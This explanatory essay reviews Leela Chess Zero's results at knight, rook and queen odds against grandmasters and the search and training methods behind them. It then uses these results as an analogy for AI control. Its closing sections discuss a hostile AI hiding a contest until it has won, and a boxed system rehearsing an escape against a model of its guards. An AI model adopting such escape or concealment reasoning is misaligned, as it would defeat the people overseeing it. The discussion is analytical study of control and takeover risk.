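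Navara and Liang are grandmasters with almost identical ratings, so their matches show how much the engine improved in nine months. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the change to a new network trained for odds play. In the three-minute games, Leela's share of the points rose from 25 to 80 per cent. The network also did well in longer games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per side plus ten seconds a move, in which Leela won 14 games, drew two and lost two. An older engine, Komodo Dragon, had won only three of 21 games against grandmasters at the same handicap.

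Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on home computers, gave the scores against Benjamin, Caruana and the one-minute players in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Caruana was then ranked second in the world. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, another of the world's best players, lost 14–2 to Leela when it played without a knight. Nakamura expected to do much better when Leela played without a rook, but he lost that match too, 9.5–4.5.

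In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat a version of Leela that starts without its queen, while the human starts without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games against strong players, who mostly had three minutes and no added time. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. After more than 400 further games, only Xiong had a winning score.

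By these results, the forecast for an engine without its queen was much too low. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) says that in blitz, where each side has a few minutes, a human needs to be close to the strength of an international master to break even with Leela at queen odds. That is a rating of about 2,400, some 900 points above the forecast. A grandmaster rated 2,500 would be the favourite, but could expect only about 64 per cent of the points. People had judged the limit of skill from engines made for a different task. They could make the same mistake about short persuasive messages, because the models in the expert contest had no special training in writing them.

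### Playing against a person, not against perfect replies

An ordinary engine looks ahead by assuming that its opponent will find the best reply. This is sensible in an even game, but when the engine starts without a queen, nearly every line of play loses against the best replies, so the assumption gives it little reason to choose one move over another.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Leela can make a quiet move, after which the opponent wins 98 per cent of the time. It can also set a trap with only one good reply. Players at the opponent's level miss that reply 30 per cent of the time, and Leela then wins. If the opponent finds it, Leela loses quickly. A search that assumes the best reply would reject the trap, but one that allows for mistakes would choose it and raise Leela's chance of winning from at most 2 per cent to 30 per cent. Kaufman makes the general point in *GM Awonder Liang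 vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024) that when two moves are equally good against perfect play, the better one is the one with the better expected result against the actual opponent.

Leela's developers took this approach in stages. In 2023 they added a setting called contempt, which adjusts the search for the difference in the players' ratings. It worked poorly when several pieces were missing, and worst when a bishop was missing, because the network played as if the bishop were still there. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) explains that a dedicated network made the setting unnecessary. To train such a network, the team has it play games a piece down against a second network that imitates human play, and the two never swap colours. According to Kolby Mcgowan, who generates these games and describes the method in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the odds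 network learns to play odds chess for one side and to predict human moves for the other. A training run now uses 400,000 games or more.

The search itself needed a further change. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, found that an ordinary search played worse at queen odds if it ran for too long, because it found the answer to each of its own traps and stopped setting them. Joshi's alternative examines the opponent's replies only briefly, then fixes how often each one will occur, mistakes included. It goes on searching the engine's own moves as deeply as before. Against a fixed opponent, the two methods won these shares of their games:

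| Positions examined per move | Ordinary search | Search that keeps the opponent fallible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Using 25 times as much computation made the results worse with the ordinary search but much better with the new one. With the new search, the bots gained about 150 Elo points against people online.

Only part of the improvement comes from exploiting human weakness. Against Stockfish, Titotal exchanged pieces at every opportunity, because trading off the bishops and knights changes the material from 39 points against 30 to 27 against 18, a larger relative advantage. Kaufman argues that avoiding even exchanges helps the weaker side against any opponent, human or machine. Two later reviewers of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* agreed that Leela had overturned its main result, but one couldn't tell whether Stockfish had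 failed because queenless positions were unfamiliar or because it didn't try to exploit mistakes. The trouble with bishops suggests that unfamiliarity mattered, and Joshi's comparison shows that assumptions about the opponent also matter a great deal.

### The opponent sets part of the ceiling

A player with a large enough handicap loses to perfect play, however skilled they are, and the handicap needn't be very large. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) defines an advantage of one unit as a 50 per cent chance of winning, and finds that removing one of White's centre pawns gives Black about that much. Kaufman estimates that a missing knight is worth three pawns, a rook four and a queen eight. Nobody has solved chess, so this is unproven, but few experts doubt that a player who starts without a knight would lose to perfect play.

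The handicap needed to make a game against a person even depends on how many mistakes that person makes. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, once estimated that a knight was worth about 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player was an international master, about 600 when that player was rated 1,800, and perhaps 50 between eight-year-olds, who lose pieces by accident so often that an extra one helps little. In Jerusalem, no human with an accuracy below 97 per cent beat Leela when it played without a rook, and some players with accuracies above 90 per cent lost. Lichess measures accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's.

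The time limit also matters. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2,909 in fast games against top grandmasters but 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Kaufman would expect a difference of about 500 points because people play better in slow games, so odds chess widens the usual gap by roughly 100. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that extra time helps the weaker player much more, so anyone who can win long games against Leela at knight odds has some shorter time limit at which the match is fair. Beating Leela in the 2026 challenge took more than 70 moves on average, so one extra second a move added over a minute to the original three minutes. Leela's performance fell by more than 100 points with the extra second, though practice may explain part of the fall because most of the slower games came later.

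The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games, its engine would be evenly matched with an international master when playing without a rook, and with a strong grandmaster (rated about 2,600) when playing without a knight. The knight estimate is based on very few games. Leela is easy to beat with much larger handicaps. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess describes beating it when it lacked both bishops and both knights, which took them roughly nine games and 40 minutes.

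The essay's author, who plotted results for many handicaps, thinks the figures somewhat overstate Leela's strength, since people may stop playing once they win consistently and may play as fast as it does. The author also guesses that Leela could improve moderately, perhaps by searching longer or by studying each opponent's past games. Nobody knows how close Leela is to the best possible play against people.

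Defenders can limit what a stronger opponent can achieve by taking longer over each decision or getting help. Kaufman's prize rules excluded anyone suspected of using an engine, because a player who copied Stockfish's moves would make almost none of the mistakes that Leela depends on. titotal suggests that people working with a less intelligent but more controllable AI might similarly defeat a more intelligent one. Chess supports this where the controllable AI is good enough to turn an advantage into a win reliably, but it does not show that such an AI would exist outside chess.

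### What chess leaves out

Chess may understate the value of intelligence, because its rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board. Players can't invent new pieces, win over their opponent's pieces or hide their own. Matt Clancy suggested in a forum comment that chess may be too constrained for radically new ideas, and that the much larger game of Go might be a better test. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* went further, arguing that real life is so far beyond human ability that even a small advantage in intelligence is probably decisive. titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side. One of titotal's readers added that a hostile AI would not let people find out there was a contest until it had already won, in which case they could not use their advantage in resources.

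In other ways chess overstates what intelligence can do. It involves no chance or hidden information, so better calculation leads fairly directly to better results, which is often not true of long-term plans in politics or business. The pieces also go exactly where the player puts them, whereas human helpers may not. And the disadvantage outside chess could be far greater than a missing queen. titotal imagines all the world's armed forces against an AI that still needs people to supply its electricity, and says that intelligence would be little defence against a missile heading for a server farm.

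Chess also offers more chances to practise than an escape attempt might. Leela learned from hundreds of thousands of games in which losing had no consequences. A boxed system that tried and failed to escape might not get another attempt, though it could rehearse if it had a good enough model of its guards. The humans in these matches could practise too: Xiong had a losing score on the first day of the challenge and won only after coming back. Guards facing an escape attempt may have no chance to learn from a first defeat.
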